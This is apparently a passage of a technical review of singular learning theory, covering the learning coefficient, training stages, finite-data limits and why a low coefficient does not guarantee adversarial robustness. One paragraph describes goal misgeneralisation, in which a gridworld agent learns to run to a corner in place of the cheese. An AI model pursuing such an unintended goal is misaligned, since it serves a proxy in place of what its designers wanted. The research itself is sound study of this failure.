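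The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters and solved small regression problems. Each input was a series of pairs (x, y), where y was a linear function of x plus noise. The function was new for every series, so the model had to infer it from the earlier pairs. Learning from the input in this way, without any change to the parameters, is called in-context learning.

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout training, smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped rising or falling. They used these plateaus as boundaries to divide each model's training into five stages. They then searched for changes in behaviour or internal structure that coincided with those stages.

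| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use word position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Other heads began to find earlier occurrences of the current token and repeat what followed |
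| Regression | 0–1,000 | It learned the best guess that ignores the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to infer the function from the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | It improved on typical inputs and got worse on unusually large ones |

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage of either model. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages. In the regression model, Hessian statistics did not clearly show the boundaries between stages, so λ appears to provide information that curvature does not. In the grokking experiments, by contrast, the two measures agreed throughout the transition.

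The method detects transitions without a test designed for each one, but only in retrospect, because a plateau becomes visible once the curve has moved on. The evidence also does not fully rule out coincidence, since Hoogland and colleagues chose what to measure after finding the boundaries, and many things change during a training run. They write that a causal connection between degeneracy and development remains to be established, and the 2025 journal version of the paper replaced "Drives" in the title with "and".

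In most transitions of the kind Chen and colleagues studied, λ rises as the model improves. In these transformers, λ fell during the third stage of the language model's training and the third and fourth stages of the regression model's. A fall in λ lowers the free energy if the loss stays the same, so it is consistent with the theory. But Hoogland and colleagues say that no existing theory fully explains these stages. In the regression model, many weights in the last normalisation layer shrank to zero, so the output came to depend on only a few internal dimensions. Changes to many other parameters then had no effect, which probably accounts for part of the fall.

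The same two stages show that a lower λ does not always make a network more reliable. The model kept improving on inputs like those in its training data, but its in-context learning got worse when Hoogland and colleagues drew the x values from a distribution with more than three times the usual variance. These inputs were unusual but not chosen by an attacker. Still, λ depends on the training distribution, so a low λ does not guarantee that a network will behave well on other distributions.

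### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its own actions, so its data change as it learns. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend Watanabe's free energy formula to this setting. They replace the loss with regret, which is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. For each parameter setting w, they estimate the regret Gₙ(w) from n recorded episodes, and weight w in proportion to φ(w) · exp(−nGₙ(w)). Because some episodes may come from older versions of the agent, the estimate weights each episode according to how likely the agent with parameters w would have been to produce it.

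They prove that the free energy near an optimal solution w₀ is nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n, plus smaller terms, where λ describes the volume of parameters with nearly minimal regret. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This assumption holds if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy.

From this they derived two qualitative predictions for ordinary training: regret should fall in sudden drops separated by plateaus, and λ should rise at each drop. They tested these on an agent, the mouse, that moves through an 11 by 11 grid to find a piece of cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. A network with 15 convolutional layers chose the moves.

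The agent usually went through three phases. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, estimates of λ in the three phases averaged 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. λ rose, as predicted, but the theory did not predict the size or timing of either jump. The agent skipped the middle phase when the cheese was in a random cell in 70% of episodes and the agent gave later rewards nearly full weight.

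As in the toy model, a low λ coincided with poor performance. An agent whose training stopped in the middle phase would run to the corner and miss the cheese unless it was on the way. Elliott and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. They argue that a Bayesian learner can favour such a policy because it is simpler, when there is too little data to outweigh its higher regret.

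The agent trained on newly sampled episodes, and Elliott and colleagues calculated its regret exactly over all 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese. There was no fixed training set to overfit, so the experiment tests the trade-off between performance and λ but not generalisation from a limited sample. Late in the final phase, the policy and its regret hardly changed while the estimate of λ gradually fell, as the network came to represent the same behaviour more simply.

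### Comparing many networks

A more direct test would be to train many networks in different ways, estimate λ for each and compare the estimates with their test errors. None of the experiments above does this. Furman and Lau say that any method for estimating λ is automatically a method for estimating Bayesian generalisation error. This is true for averaged predictions under Watanabe's assumptions, but whether it holds for a single network trained by gradient descent is an open question.

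Researchers have made this kind of comparison for an older measure, *Takeuchi's information criterion*, which estimates the gap between test and training loss from the variability of the gradients across examples and the curvature of the loss. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) reports rank correlations of −0.46, −0.63, −0.19 and 0.28 between an approximation of the criterion and the measured gap for four small architectures on a reduced version of MNIST. A useful measure of the gap should have a clearly positive correlation. The criterion did well only for networks with many parameters per training example, which behave almost like linear models during training. λ needs the same test, because a measure with a sound derivation can fail on ordinary networks.

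Such a test would have to compare λ with the test error rather than with the gap between test and training loss. The gap depends on the singular fluctuation ν, so a weak correlation between it and λ would not contradict the theory. The test would also have to account for the training loss, because the full-model estimates for Pythia-1B mostly reflected the model's loss before sampling, and a correlation between estimated λ and test error could arise in the same way.

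Comparing λ between different architectures may be useless for predicting which generalises better. In a footnote, Lakkapragada describes an experiment on fitting sine waves. A wide ReLU network had a smaller estimated λ than a linear model built from sine waves, even though the network memorised the data and the linear model generalised. The network's λ was low because it had so many degenerate directions. Lakkapragada did not publish the numbers, so this is weak evidence, but the theory does not rule out such a result.

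Lakkapragada's other experiments varied the difficulty of the task. For two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, estimates of the learning coefficient λ followed the theoretical curve r(200 − r)/2, where r is the number of hidden units, but were 11% to 13% too low. For autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it, the estimate rose almost exactly linearly with the number of dimensions in the data. A higher λ in these experiments reflected a larger problem or model, and did not by itself indicate worse generalisation.

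The estimates were also too low for polynomials of degree up to 1,000, which Lakkapragada fitted to 500 data points. These are regular models, so λ should be half the number of coefficients. The estimator's sampling probably missed directions in which the loss was almost flat, since a power such as x⁵⁰⁰ is practically zero over most of the short interval to which x was restricted. The data were also limited, because 500 points can determine at most 500 coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests instead that the short interval allows different coefficients to produce the same function, and that such models may therefore generalise better than expected. But two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients, so the low estimates give no reason to expect better predictions.

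## Does the Bayesian theory apply to gradient descent and finite data?

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner whose dataset grows without limit, but these experiments trained networks by gradient descent on finite data. Gradient descent might not be biased towards solutions with low λ in the way the posterior is. The dataset size n might also be too small for λ to describe the region the posterior occupies.

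### Where gradient descent stops

In the earlier example K = a²b⁴, the local coefficient is 1/4 at every point on the axis b = 0 and 1/2 at the other optimal points, where a = 0. As n grows, the posterior therefore puts nearly all of its probability near b = 0.

Gradient descent with very small steps behaves differently. It changes a at the rate −2ab⁴ and b at the rate −4a²b³, which keeps 2a² − b² constant. So it ends on the axis b = 0 if 2a² > b² at the start, and on the axis a = 0 if 2a² < b². From a random starting point with a and b between −1 and 1, it reaches b = 0, the axis with the lower λ, 65% of the time. This is a mild bias towards low λ, but it depends on the starting point, and more data would not strengthen it.

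Noise could make gradient descent behave more like sampling from the posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise of equal strength in every direction, and with small enough steps its long-run distribution is the posterior. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the choice of batch. If this noise also had the same variance everywhere, σ² per example in each direction, training with learning rate η and batches of B examples would resemble sampling with weight exp(−L/T), where L is the training loss and T = ησ²/(2B). For the posterior given n examples, T = 1/n. With η = 0.1, B = 100 and σ² = 1, training would therefore resemble Bayesian learning from 2,000 examples, whatever the actual size of the dataset.

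Real batch noise varies across parameter space. With squared error, every example's gradient is zero at a solution that fits all the examples exactly, so the noise vanishes and training stops there. Even with suitable noise, training might be too short to move between solutions. This may be why some runs of the toy model never went from the pentagon to the hexagon.

The parameters also have to move far enough for singularities to matter. Some initialisations of very wide networks produce a lazy regime, in which training only fits output weights to fixed random features. Watanabe treats this as a regular model without phase transitions. He considers it a poor description of practical deep learning, because networks that learn their features perform better. He also proves that, for any data, a Bayesian learner that learns its features has an expected free energy no higher than the average for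 one that fixes them at random, but no such result exists for gradient descent.

Levine suggests that Bayesian learning and gradient descent are closer than they appear. He cites work by Khan and Rue that derives stochastic gradient descent and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. But an approximation need not preserve the preference for low λ, which depends on the detailed shape of the posterior near singularities.

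### Langevin dynamics along the set of perfect solutions

The strongest mathematical argument that noisy gradient descent prefers low λ comes from Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. He studies the continuous-time process

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

where V is the loss on a fixed training set, with minimum value zero, and B is Brownian motion, a continuous form of random noise. A large β corresponds to a small learning rate of 1/β. The process starts at a perfect solution, where V = 0, and a large β keeps it close to the set of such solutions. Larsson wants to know how it moves along this set.

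He works through losses that are products of even powers, such as V = a²b⁴. Suppose the process starts on the axis a = 0, with b = 1. The noise makes a fluctuate rapidly around zero, and βa²b⁴ averages 1/2. The gradient with respect to b is 4a²b³, so the average push towards the origin is 2/b. The valley around the axis is wider near the origin, so the noise in a moves the process towards the wider part.

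The push grows without limit as b approaches zero, and the process always reaches the origin. It then continues along the axis b = 0, where λ is 1/4. On that axis the push towards the origin is only 1/(2a), which is too weak to trap the process at the origin, and it never returns to the axis with the higher coefficient. In Larsson's scaling, one unit of time corresponds to 1/η² training steps. Starting from b = 1, the process takes half a unit on average to reach the origin, or about 500,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

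Larsson's theorem applies to any analytic loss. He divides the set of perfect solutions into strata, each containing the points with the same λ and multiplicity m. A stratum is deeper if its λ is lower, or if its λ is the same and its m is higher. For each stratum he studies the Dirichlet form,

∫ ∇f · ∇g · exp(−βV) dx

Here f and g are smooth test functions, and the values of this integral for all such functions determine the process. Larsson proves that the integral, when multiplied by β^λ · (log β)^(1−m), converges to a similar one on the stratum alone. This holds for test functions that are zero near deeper strata and whose gradients are tangent to the stratum.

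The limit defines a random process on the stratum. The process can leave the stratum only by reaching a deeper one or the edge of the region under study. This suggests that training moves through progressively deeper strata and ends in the deepest one it can reach without leaving the set of perfect solutions.

Larsson has not yet proved that the paths themselves converge to this limit, or combined the processes on the separate strata into one. The argument also requires an analytic loss and noise of equal strength in all directions, though it allows weight decay. The result covers connected sets of local minima but not moves between solutions with different losses, which make up most of the transitions seen in training.

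Another gap is that V is the training loss, whereas Watanabe's λ is the coefficient of the population loss. The two losses can have very different coefficients. If a large network predicts one number per example and fits n examples exactly, each example typically imposes one condition on the parameters. The coefficient of the training loss is then n/2, whatever function the network has learned between the examples. Larsson leaves the connection between the two losses as an open problem.

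Noise can also make training favour some solutions over others when λ is the same for all of them. In 2022, Li and colleagues studied the case in which the perfect solutions form a smooth surface and the loss curves upwards in every direction away from it. They showed that noisy training drifts towards the parts of the surface where this curvature is small. Since λ is half the number of curved directions everywhere on such a surface, ordinary flatness determines where training goes.

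### Opposing staircases

The local learning coefficient is not defined before the loss reaches a minimum, which is when much of training takes place. Levine's open problem "Opposing staircases" concerns this difficulty in deep linear networks. It builds on a solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for uncorrelated inputs with equal variance.

The target matrix of such a network can be split into independent modes, each with a strength s (its singular value). If a two-layer network starts with small, balanced weights that line up with these modes, the strength a that it has learned for each mode follows

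τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. Learning is slow while a is small, then speeds up and levels off at s. Suppose τ = 1, the target has modes of strength 3 and 1, and a starts at 0.001 for both. The network reaches half of the stronger mode at time 1.3 and half of the weaker one at time 3.5. The loss starts near 5, drops to about 0.5, stays there for a while and then drops to zero.

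On each plateau, the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill. The usual definition uses the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most ε higher. Near a saddle, many parameters have a lower loss, so this volume does not shrink to zero as ε does. Levine asks for a quantity that makes sense at saddles, and for a proof or disproof that it increases each time the loss drops.

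Aoyagi's formula gives a reason to expect λ to climb. For a network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs, λ is 37.5 if the target has rank 0, 47 if it has rank 5 and 50 if it has rank 10. But these are values at the minima of three different losses, not at successive saddles of one loss.

Levine's suggested candidate counts the parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. This fails even for a two-layer network with one weight per layer, whose loss is ½(s − ab)², with a saddle at a = b = 0. Near the saddle, the loss differs from its saddle value by about −s·ab, so the condition becomes |ab| ≤ ε/s. This region's area is proportional to ε·log(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. At the minimum, where ab = s, the exponent is 1/2, so the exponent falls as the loss falls.

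The candidate exponent also fails in larger networks. Near any saddle, the points where the loss crosses its saddle value form a surface with one dimension fewer than the parameter space, so the exponent cannot exceed 1. In a two-layer linear network it is exactly 1 at every saddle, however many modes the network has learned. A measure that rises in steps as the network learns more modes would therefore have to be a different quantity.

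Levine also proposes running the estimator of Lau and colleagues along a simulated staircase, because it returns a number at any parameter setting. At a saddle, however, the estimator's sampler moves downhill. In the quadratic approximation, a direction with curvature −μ contributes −½·nβμ/(γ − nβμ) to the estimate if γ is larger than nβμ. If γ is smaller, nothing holds the sampler near the saddle. The estimates that rose during training in the toy model look like the second staircase, but nobody has defined the quantity they estimate between minima.

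### How much detail the data can resolve

Even for a Bayesian learner, λ matters only once n is large enough. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the n required can be far larger than any dataset anyone could collect. He accepts that free energy controls Bayesian generalisation and that the estimator measures something useful, but disputes that the estimate mainly reflects the geometry of a singularity.

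His example is a tanh network with one input, one output and 128 hidden units:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x)

The model has 256 weights and no biases. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the true function is zero. This setup should suit singular learning theory well because the model is analytic and its most singular solutions are known.

Vaintrob writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials of increasing degree k, which are uncorrelated under the normal distribution. The loss is then proportional to the sum of their squared coefficients. Only odd degrees occur because tanh is an odd function. For random networks with input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficients shrink roughly like exp(−π√k).

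With n examples, the posterior hardly responds to differences in loss much smaller than 1/n. It can therefore ignore any mode whose squared coefficient is well below that. Each remaining mode adds at most 1/2 to the estimate. If we set all constant factors to 1, the limits are:

| Examples n | Modes that matter | Upper limit on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 million | 10 | 5 |
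| 1 billion | 22 | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 39 | 19.5 |

Vaintrob believed that λ was 64 for this network. An estimate of 64 requires 128 modes, which would take about 6 × 10²¹ examples by this count. He concluded that the singularity would be visible only at data sizes "larger than the size of the visible universe".

At realistic n, Vaintrob expects the estimate to grow in proportion to (log n)², so the free energy would grow like (log n)³ instead of λ log n. A sampling experiment agreed with this, but he warns that such measurements are delicate, and he has no proof. Fewer modes matter than the limiting theory assumes, so a Bayesian learner should predict better than λ/n implies.

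The same thing happens in regular models. If the input weights are fixed, Watanabe's calculation gives an expected error of approximately

(1/2n) · sum over h of nν_h/(nν_h + 1)

where the ν_h are the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products between the hidden units' outputs. For 128 hidden units this approaches 64/n, but only once nν_h is large for every h. Most of the eigenvalues are tiny because the tanh curves are so similar. Lakkapragada's polynomial experiments probably had the same problem. The size of n is therefore a general limitation of large-sample formulas, and singularities are not its cause.

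### Correcting the limiting value

Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, pointed out in the comments that 64 was wrong. Watanabe told Vaintrob the same by email, and Vaintrob accepted the correction. The exact formula for tanh networks given earlier, which Watanabe credits to his 2005 work with Aoyagi, has k = 11 here and gives

λ = (128 + 11² + 11)/(4·11 + 2) = 260/46 ≈ 5.65

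Watanabe's inputs are uniform and Vaintrob's are normal, but this should make no practical difference to λ, because near the singularity the choice of distribution mainly changes constant factors.

Vaintrob considered the solutions in which every output weight is zero and the input weights are arbitrary. At a typical such solution, the local coefficient is indeed 64. The coefficient is much lower at the origin, where the input weights are also zero, because the higher powers of x almost vanish there. Vaintrob had assumed that it was no lower.

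With the correction, the number of examples required in this case is no longer astronomical. An estimate of 5.65 needs only 12 modes, which by the same rough count takes about 3.5 million examples. The neglected constants could change this figure by a factor of ten or more, but 3.5 million is within the range of real datasets. With 10,000 examples, the estimate would still be well below λ.

The problem returns for wider networks. With 10,000 hidden units, λ is 50, which needs 100 modes and about 10¹⁹ examples. The number of examples needed grows roughly like exp(4.4·H^(1/4)), where H is the width. In reply to the correction, Vaintrob said that the basic problem remained, and this calculation supports him for very wide networks.

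His original figure of 64 is still correct for the local coefficient at a typical solution with zero output weights, and no realistic dataset could bring an estimate close to that value. Experiments on trained networks estimate local coefficients, so this version of the objection may matter more than the one about the global value.

### Replies from the theory's defenders

Gerraty replied that the argument depends on λ growing with width, which does not always happen. He cited a theorem of Aoyagi's which implies that, for a linear network followed by a softmax (which turns outputs into probabilities), λ does not depend on width once the hidden layer is wide enough. The same can hold for ReLU networks. The amount of data needed might then stay constant as these networks get wider. Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower for linear networks.

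Another participant pointed to work by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet on language data. Chen and Murfet also split the problem into modes, cut off the small ones and study how estimates of the local learning coefficient depend on what remains. On this view, an estimate describes the geometry of a simplified loss that contains only the stronger patterns. Vaintrob found the work interesting but replied that it simplifies the data and then studies the geometry of the resulting landscape, whereas he wants a theory of how the many weak effects in a network combine at a given scale.

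Both approaches make the estimate depend on a resolution. They disagree about whether a singularity is still the right description once that resolution has been chosen. Vaintrob's main reason for doubt is that singularities are unstable, because a tiny change to the loss can remove one. Consider

K = w⁴ + 10⁻⁶·w²

This has an ordinary quadratic minimum, so it is not singular and λ = 1/2. But the quadratic term matters only when K is below about 10⁻¹², so the minimum is highly degenerate at every practical scale. With a million examples, a Bayesian learner would behave almost exactly as if the loss were w⁴ and λ were 1/4.

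A defender could answer that w⁴ is still the best simple description at that scale. Vaintrob partly agrees, comparing singularities to symmetries in physics, which are useful idealisations even when real systems obey them only approximately. He expects singularities to matter in small parts of a network, such as the few frequencies it uses for modular addition, once one has accounted for larger and less interesting effects.

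He also makes two exceptions to his criticism, one for highly symmetric tasks on linear networks and shallow networks with quadratic activations, and one for models with about 20 parameters or fewer. The theory predicted the sample size at which a transition occurs well in the toy model of superposition, but that model has only 18 parameters, so this success is weak evidence about large networks.

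### Networks with kinks

ReLU networks raise a narrower objection. The volume formula and Larsson's result both require an analytic loss, and the kink in the ReLU function can violate this even after averaging over inputs. Suppose the model is f(x) = max(0, x − b), the true function is zero and the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. For b between −1 and 1,

K(b) = (1 − b)³/12

and for b above 1, K is exactly zero because the unit never switches on. No analytic function can be zero on a whole interval and positive next to it. The volume of nearly optimal parameters does not shrink to zero here, so its exponent is 0, whereas Watanabe's theorem always gives a positive λ.

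One response is to study networks with smooth alternatives to ReLU, which modern transformers often use, as Levine notes. Another is to analyse ReLU networks region by region, as Aoyagi does for those with one hidden layer.

One can also replace ReLU with a smooth function that bends very sharply where ReLU has its kink. The theorem applies to the smooth network, which would make almost the same predictions as the ReLU network on any realistic dataset. If their limiting coefficients differ, the difference can appear only when n is large enough for the data to resolve the bend. In practice, the ReLU objection therefore becomes part of the objection about finite data.

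### What an estimate measures at finite n

Even if gradient descent does not sample the posterior and n is too small to reveal the limiting coefficient, an estimate still measures how the volume of nearby low-loss parameters changes with the tolerance. It is roughly the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at a tolerance of about 1/(nβ). For K = w⁴ + 10⁻⁶·w², this slope is close to 1/4 at ordinary tolerances and rises to 1/2 at extremely small ones. An estimate is therefore hard to interpret without its value of nβ, and a curve over many values would be more informative. Ji and colleagues' curve for Pythia-1B had no plateau, so no single number could have summarised it.

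For a Bayesian learner, this slope is more useful than λ. Without sampling noise, one more example raises the free energy by about λ̂(n)/n, the finite-data version of λ/n, where λ̂(n) is the slope at tolerance 1/n. For Vaintrob's network at n = 10,000, this gives an upper bound of roughly 2/n on the expected error, whereas the asymptotic theory gives 5.65/n.

The standard estimator uses β = 1/log n, so it does not measure the slope at quite this scale. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, and only 6 of Vaintrob's modes matter instead of 10. The estimate could therefore understate the complexity relevant to prediction, even if the sampler works perfectly.

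Some of the theory's guarantees no longer hold at finite tolerance. A smooth change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged but can alter the slope at a given ε, so estimates are fully comparable only between networks with the same parameterisation and the same nβ. A low estimate also does not explain why training reached a solution. If the estimate falls while the loss stays constant, the network has probably moved to a region where its loss is less sensitive to changes in the parameters. To show that the extra volume caused this move, we would need evidence about training, such as a change in how often runs reach that region when the noise gets stronger.

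## Why a low average error leaves adversarial error open

The learning coefficient λ describes how an average, the population loss, changes when the parameters move. An attacker leaves the trained parameters w* alone and looks for a maximum:

max over allowed r of ℓ(w*, x + r, y)

where ℓ is the loss on a single example and r is the change to the input. A low average does not limit this maximum. The average can be low even though the network fails on some rare inputs, and inputs that the data distribution never produces do not affect it at all. No camera would produce a photograph with a carefully computed pattern of pixel changes, so the population loss contains practically no information about how a network handles one.

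Even when a classifier's loss at an input x is low, it can fail on inputs very close to x. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) states this as a theorem for classifiers with two classes. The loss at a point can be arbitrarily low and the margin arbitrarily large while the local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input nearby, exceeds any given number. For example, the score of the right class could exceed the other score by 10·cos(1000x). At x = 0 the lead is 10 and the loss is about 0.00005, but at x = 0.0031 the lead is about −10, so the classifier picks the wrong class. The theorem shows only that such functions are possible, and training might never produce one.

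There is one general link between the two kinds of sensitivity. Let W be the first-layer weight matrix and g the gradient of the output with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to W is then g·xᵀ, and the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg. It follows that

‖gradient in x‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖gradient in W‖ / ‖x‖

So if the output at x hardly changes when the first-layer weights move slightly, it also hardly changes when x moves slightly, provided the weights are not too large. But λ depends neither on the size of the weights nor on how steep the loss is. This inequality may therefore support a connection between sharpness and robustness, but it does not give one between λ and robustness.

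### A regression with two inputs

A made-up regression with two parameters shows how far clean and adversarial error can come apart. Let

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + Gaussian noise of variance 1

where the true parameters are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so x₂ is irrelevant. The inputs are independent with mean zero. x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has standard deviation δ, which gives

K(w) = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½δ²w₂²

For every δ above zero this is an ordinary bowl, so λ = 1. If the prior is wide enough not to matter, the expected error is λ/n = 1/n, however little x₂ varies.

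The fitted w₂ differs from zero by chance, and its typical size is 1/(δ√n). Now let an attacker move x₂ by 0.5. The correct output stays the same, but the prediction shifts by 0.5·w₂. With 10,000 examples, the typical values are:

| δ | λ | Expected clean error | Size of w₂ | Shift under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.5 |
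| 0 | 1/2 | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first three rows, w₂ always adds 1/(2n) to the clean error. When x₂ hardly varies, a large error in w₂ adds little to the average error, so the data constrain w₂ only weakly. The attacker can move x₂ outside its usual range. At δ = 0.01, a move of 0.5 is fifty standard deviations.

At δ = 0, x₂ is zero in every example, so the gradient with respect to w₂ is also zero and gradient descent leaves w₂ at its initial value. The last row is for an initial value drawn from a standard normal distribution. Compared with δ = 1, λ and the clean error are half as large, but the attack is a hundred times more effective. If training had started from w₂ = 0, the attack would have had no effect, but the loss and λ would have been the same.

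A Bayesian learner copes somewhat better than a single fitted network, whose output does not show when a prediction has become less certain. At δ = 0, the learner's posterior for w₂ equals the prior, so if the prior is symmetric around zero, the attack makes the prediction less certain but does not shift its average. At δ = 0.01, the attack typically shifts the average prediction by 0.5 and raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.12.

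Anyone who took a low value of the standard estimator as a sign of robustness would rank these models in the wrong order. With nβ = n/log n ≈ 1,086 and a localisation strength γ of 1, the estimator gives about 1.00 at δ = 1, 0.55 at δ = 0.01 and 0.50 at δ = 0. The estimate falls as the fit becomes easier to attack, because the loss is nearly flat in the direction that the attacker exploits.

A simple remedy in this example is to add random noise of standard deviation 1 to x₂ during training while leaving y unchanged. Even at δ = 0, the data then constrain w₂ to about 0.01, and the attack shifts the output by only 0.005. The noise also raises λ from 1/2 to 1, so here the more robust fit has the higher coefficient.

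### Two kinds of degeneracy

In other models, degeneracy does an attacker no good. Let x₂ have variance 1 and replace w₂ by a product of two parameters:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + a·b·x₂

The true function still has w₁ = 1 and does not depend on x₂, so K = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½a²b² and λ = 1, compared with 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters. The regression with δ = 0 had λ = 1/2, compared with 1 for a regular model with two parameters. The degeneracy lowers λ by 1/2 in both cases, but in the new model the data constrain the product ab to about 0.01, so the attack shifts the output by only 0.005.

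The two models differ in the inputs for which a parameter can change without affecting the output. When a = b = 0, either parameter can change on its own without affecting the output for any input. In the regression with δ = 0, changing w₂ leaves the output unchanged only when x₂ = 0, which is true of the data but not of the attacker's inputs. The population loss is flat in both cases, so λ does not reflect this difference.

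Unused hidden units, which Levine also uses as an example of degeneracy, are harmless. When a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights do not affect the output for any input, ordinary or adversarial. A network with many unused units can therefore have a λ far below half its number of parameters without being more sensitive to its inputs.

A low λ can even accompany robustness. In linear regression on n examples with D independent inputs, each of variance 1, λ = D/2 and the vector of errors in the fitted weights has a typical length of √(D/n). An attack of Euclidean length 0.5 can therefore add an error of about 0.5·√(D/n), or 0.5·√(2λ/n). At 10,000 examples, this is 0.016 for λ = 5 and 0.05 for λ = 50. When the inputs vary equally in every direction, a lower λ means a smaller chance error for the attacker to exploit. When λ is low because the inputs hardly vary in some direction,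 the model can instead be less robust.

Two solutions can also differ in λ and be equally robust. In the linear network with two 2×2 matrices and a zero target, some exact solutions have a local coefficient of 2 and others 3/2, but all output zero for every input. More generally, if the data distribution covers every input an attacker could use, all exact solutions compute the same continuous function and so have the same adversarial examples. λ can be related to robustness only among solutions that compute different functions, either because the data distribution misses some of those inputs or because training has not reached an exact solution.

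### Attacks perpendicular to the data

Image datasets leave such gaps. In MNIST, 86 of 784 directions account for 90% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 98 of 3,072 do. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued in 2016 that this matters for adversarial examples. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) summarises their view, the boundary between two classes tilts to lie close to the data along directions of low variance. The regression with a small δ tilts in the same way, since its prediction depends on an input that barely varies and should not matter.

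*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a result that resembles the δ = 0 case. The network has d inputs and m hidden ReLU units, and the data lie in a linear subspace with q directions perpendicular to it. The incoming weights start as random numbers of variance 1/d, and training changes only these weights. Each gradient step adds multiples of training inputs to a unit's weight vector. The inputs have no perpendicular component, so the perpendicular part of every weight vector keeps its random initial value.

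These leftover weights make the output sensitive to perpendicular changes. If k units are active at an input, the perpendicular part of the output's gradient has length at least

√(kq/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−q/16) over the initial weights. For 784 inputs, an 86-dimensional subspace and half the units active, the bound is 0.47. An input whose coordinates are around 1 has length 28, while the outputs at the training points nearest the boundary grow at most like a power of log d. A perturbation much shorter than the input might therefore be enough to change the label.

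A large gradient does not guarantee this, so Melamed and colleagues construct a perturbation and prove that it works. Only its sign and length vary between inputs in the subspace. It raises the output of active units that count against the current label, without raising the output of those that count for that label. The proof requires q to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units with the MNIST-sized numbers above. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their technique, and the gradient bound does not require it.

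In this setting, robustness can change without any change in λ. The mq perpendicular weight components do not affect the loss, so they contribute nothing to λ. Setting them to zero after training would remove the perpendicular gradient but leave the loss and the local coefficient unchanged.

Smaller initial weights have a similar effect, because the leftover part shrinks in proportion. Weight decay multiplies it by a constant slightly below 1 at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay strength of 0.001 and d = 784, the bound on the perpendicular gradient takes about 37,000 steps to fall to 1/√d. Melamed and colleagues also tried smaller initial weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. The network became harder to fool with perpendicular or unrestricted attacks, but attacks within the subspace worked almost as well as before.

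Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, doubt that leftover weights are the main cause in practice, because if training continues long enough, the trained part of the weights grows until the leftover part is negligible beside it. They assume instead that the data form several clusters, each close to its own low-dimensional flat piece of the input space and shifted away from the others by a random vector. The shift helps to identify the cluster, so the network learns to use it, including in directions that carry no other information.

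They prove that such a network classifies new points from the clusters correctly with high probability. As the number of extra dimensions grows, however, the change per pixel needed for an off-manifold attack (one that leaves the flat pieces) tends to zero, while the attack's total Euclidean length levels off above zero. In simulations, smaller initial weights and weight decay improved robustness slightly, but the networks remained vulnerable to these attacks. The weakness here comes from learning features that lower the loss, so an attacker doesn't need degenerate directions.

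Haldar, Xing and Song also trained image classifiers to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. Each classifier had about 99% accuracy and a training loss of about 0.02. One estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension stayed between 29 and 31, while the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200. With the same limit on the change per pixel, the networks for larger images were easier to fool. Part of this effect follows from the limit itself, because an image with 25 times as many pixels allows a total change with five times the Euclidean length. Still, the difference could not be predicted from accuracy and loss on unaltered images.

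In another test, they added a plain grey border to MNIST images. The border doesn't change the distances between images, but smaller attacks then fooled the network, whether they measured attack size by total length or by the change per pixel. Although they used a convolutional network, the effect on λ is easy to work out in a fully connected one, where the weights on a constant border act only as an extra bias. If the units already have biases, the border adds parameters without changing λ, but it gives the attacker hundreds of new inputs to alter.

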